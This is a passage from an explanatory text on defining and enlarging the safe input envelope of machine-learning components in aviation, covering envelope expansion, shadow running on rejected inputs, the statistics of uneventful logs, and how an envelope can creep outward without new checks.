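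Written exclusions must override the envelope because a use can be dangerous even when its inputs are familiar. If experts know that a component fails when a particular sensor ices over, the rule should switch the component off whenever that happens, even if every other measurement looks normal.

### Enlarging a region after deployment

Operators soon meet safe inputs that the original region excludes. Kaakai and colleagues ask developers to analyse outliers found in service and, where appropriate, redefine the region. In their example, cargo aircraft take off faster than Mach 0.4, so the revised region extends to Mach 0.5. Changing the limit only adds a requirement that the model work at these higher speeds. Meeting it may take retraining, and engineers need data and tests from the new range before relying on the model there.

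Sometimes engineers correct the description by adding a parameter instead of widening a range. If they add air temperature, old records that lack it no longer show which conditions the checks covered. The supported region may then shrink until someone recovers the temperatures or repeats the checks.

Flight testers enlarge an aircraft's operating region carefully, using a method called *envelope expansion*. To find out whether the wings will start to flutter at high speed, test crews fly at one speed, make the structure vibrate and measure how quickly the vibration dies away. They compare the result with predictions before trying a slightly higher speed. If the vibration takes longer to die away at each step, they can tell that they are approaching the limit while the aircraft is still safe. Eight passes recorded without margins, like those in the two-cluster example, give no such warning.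 Engineers who record a margin with each pass can learn much more from safe data, provided the margin shrinks before a failure.

For a deployed model, a cautious procedure might run as follows:

1. Record the inputs that the envelope rejects, along with the conditions around them.
2. Run the model on those inputs without acting on its output.
3. Compare a sample of its answers with a trusted reference.
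4. Have experts look for hazards specific to the new conditions.
5. Add the inputs that passed, keep the failures as negative examples, and recalibrate on fresh data.

Running the model in the background matters because a rejected input normally goes to the fallback, so an uneventful flight outside the envelope is evidence only about the fallback. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on the opening chapters of EASA's proposed third issue, describes a similar arrangement in which systems run in "shadow operations" to gather real-world data.

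Even when the model was in control, an uneventful record is much weaker evidence than a check. The 299 passed tests mentioned earlier are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. If engineers have only a log, and one error in 50 leads to a report, only 0.02 per cent of records will produce a report at a 1 per cent failure rate. The same confidence then requires about 15,000 independent records without a report. In most systems, the figure of one in 50 is itself a guess. If nobody can notice a kind of error, no number of records without a report will rule it out.

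Treating uneventful inputs as verified can also let a region spread without new checks. Suppose the checked altitude differences run from 0 to 200 feet and the envelope accepts anything within 100 feet of a positive example, so it initially accepts up to 300 feet. If an encounter at 300 feet passes without incident and the operator adds it as a positive example, the envelope extends to 400 feet. Adding an uneventful encounter at 400 feet extends it to 500 feet, which is in the gap in the two-cluster example where nobody has checked the network. The operator can prevent this by keeping checked examples separate from merely uneventful ones and measuring distance only from the checked ones.
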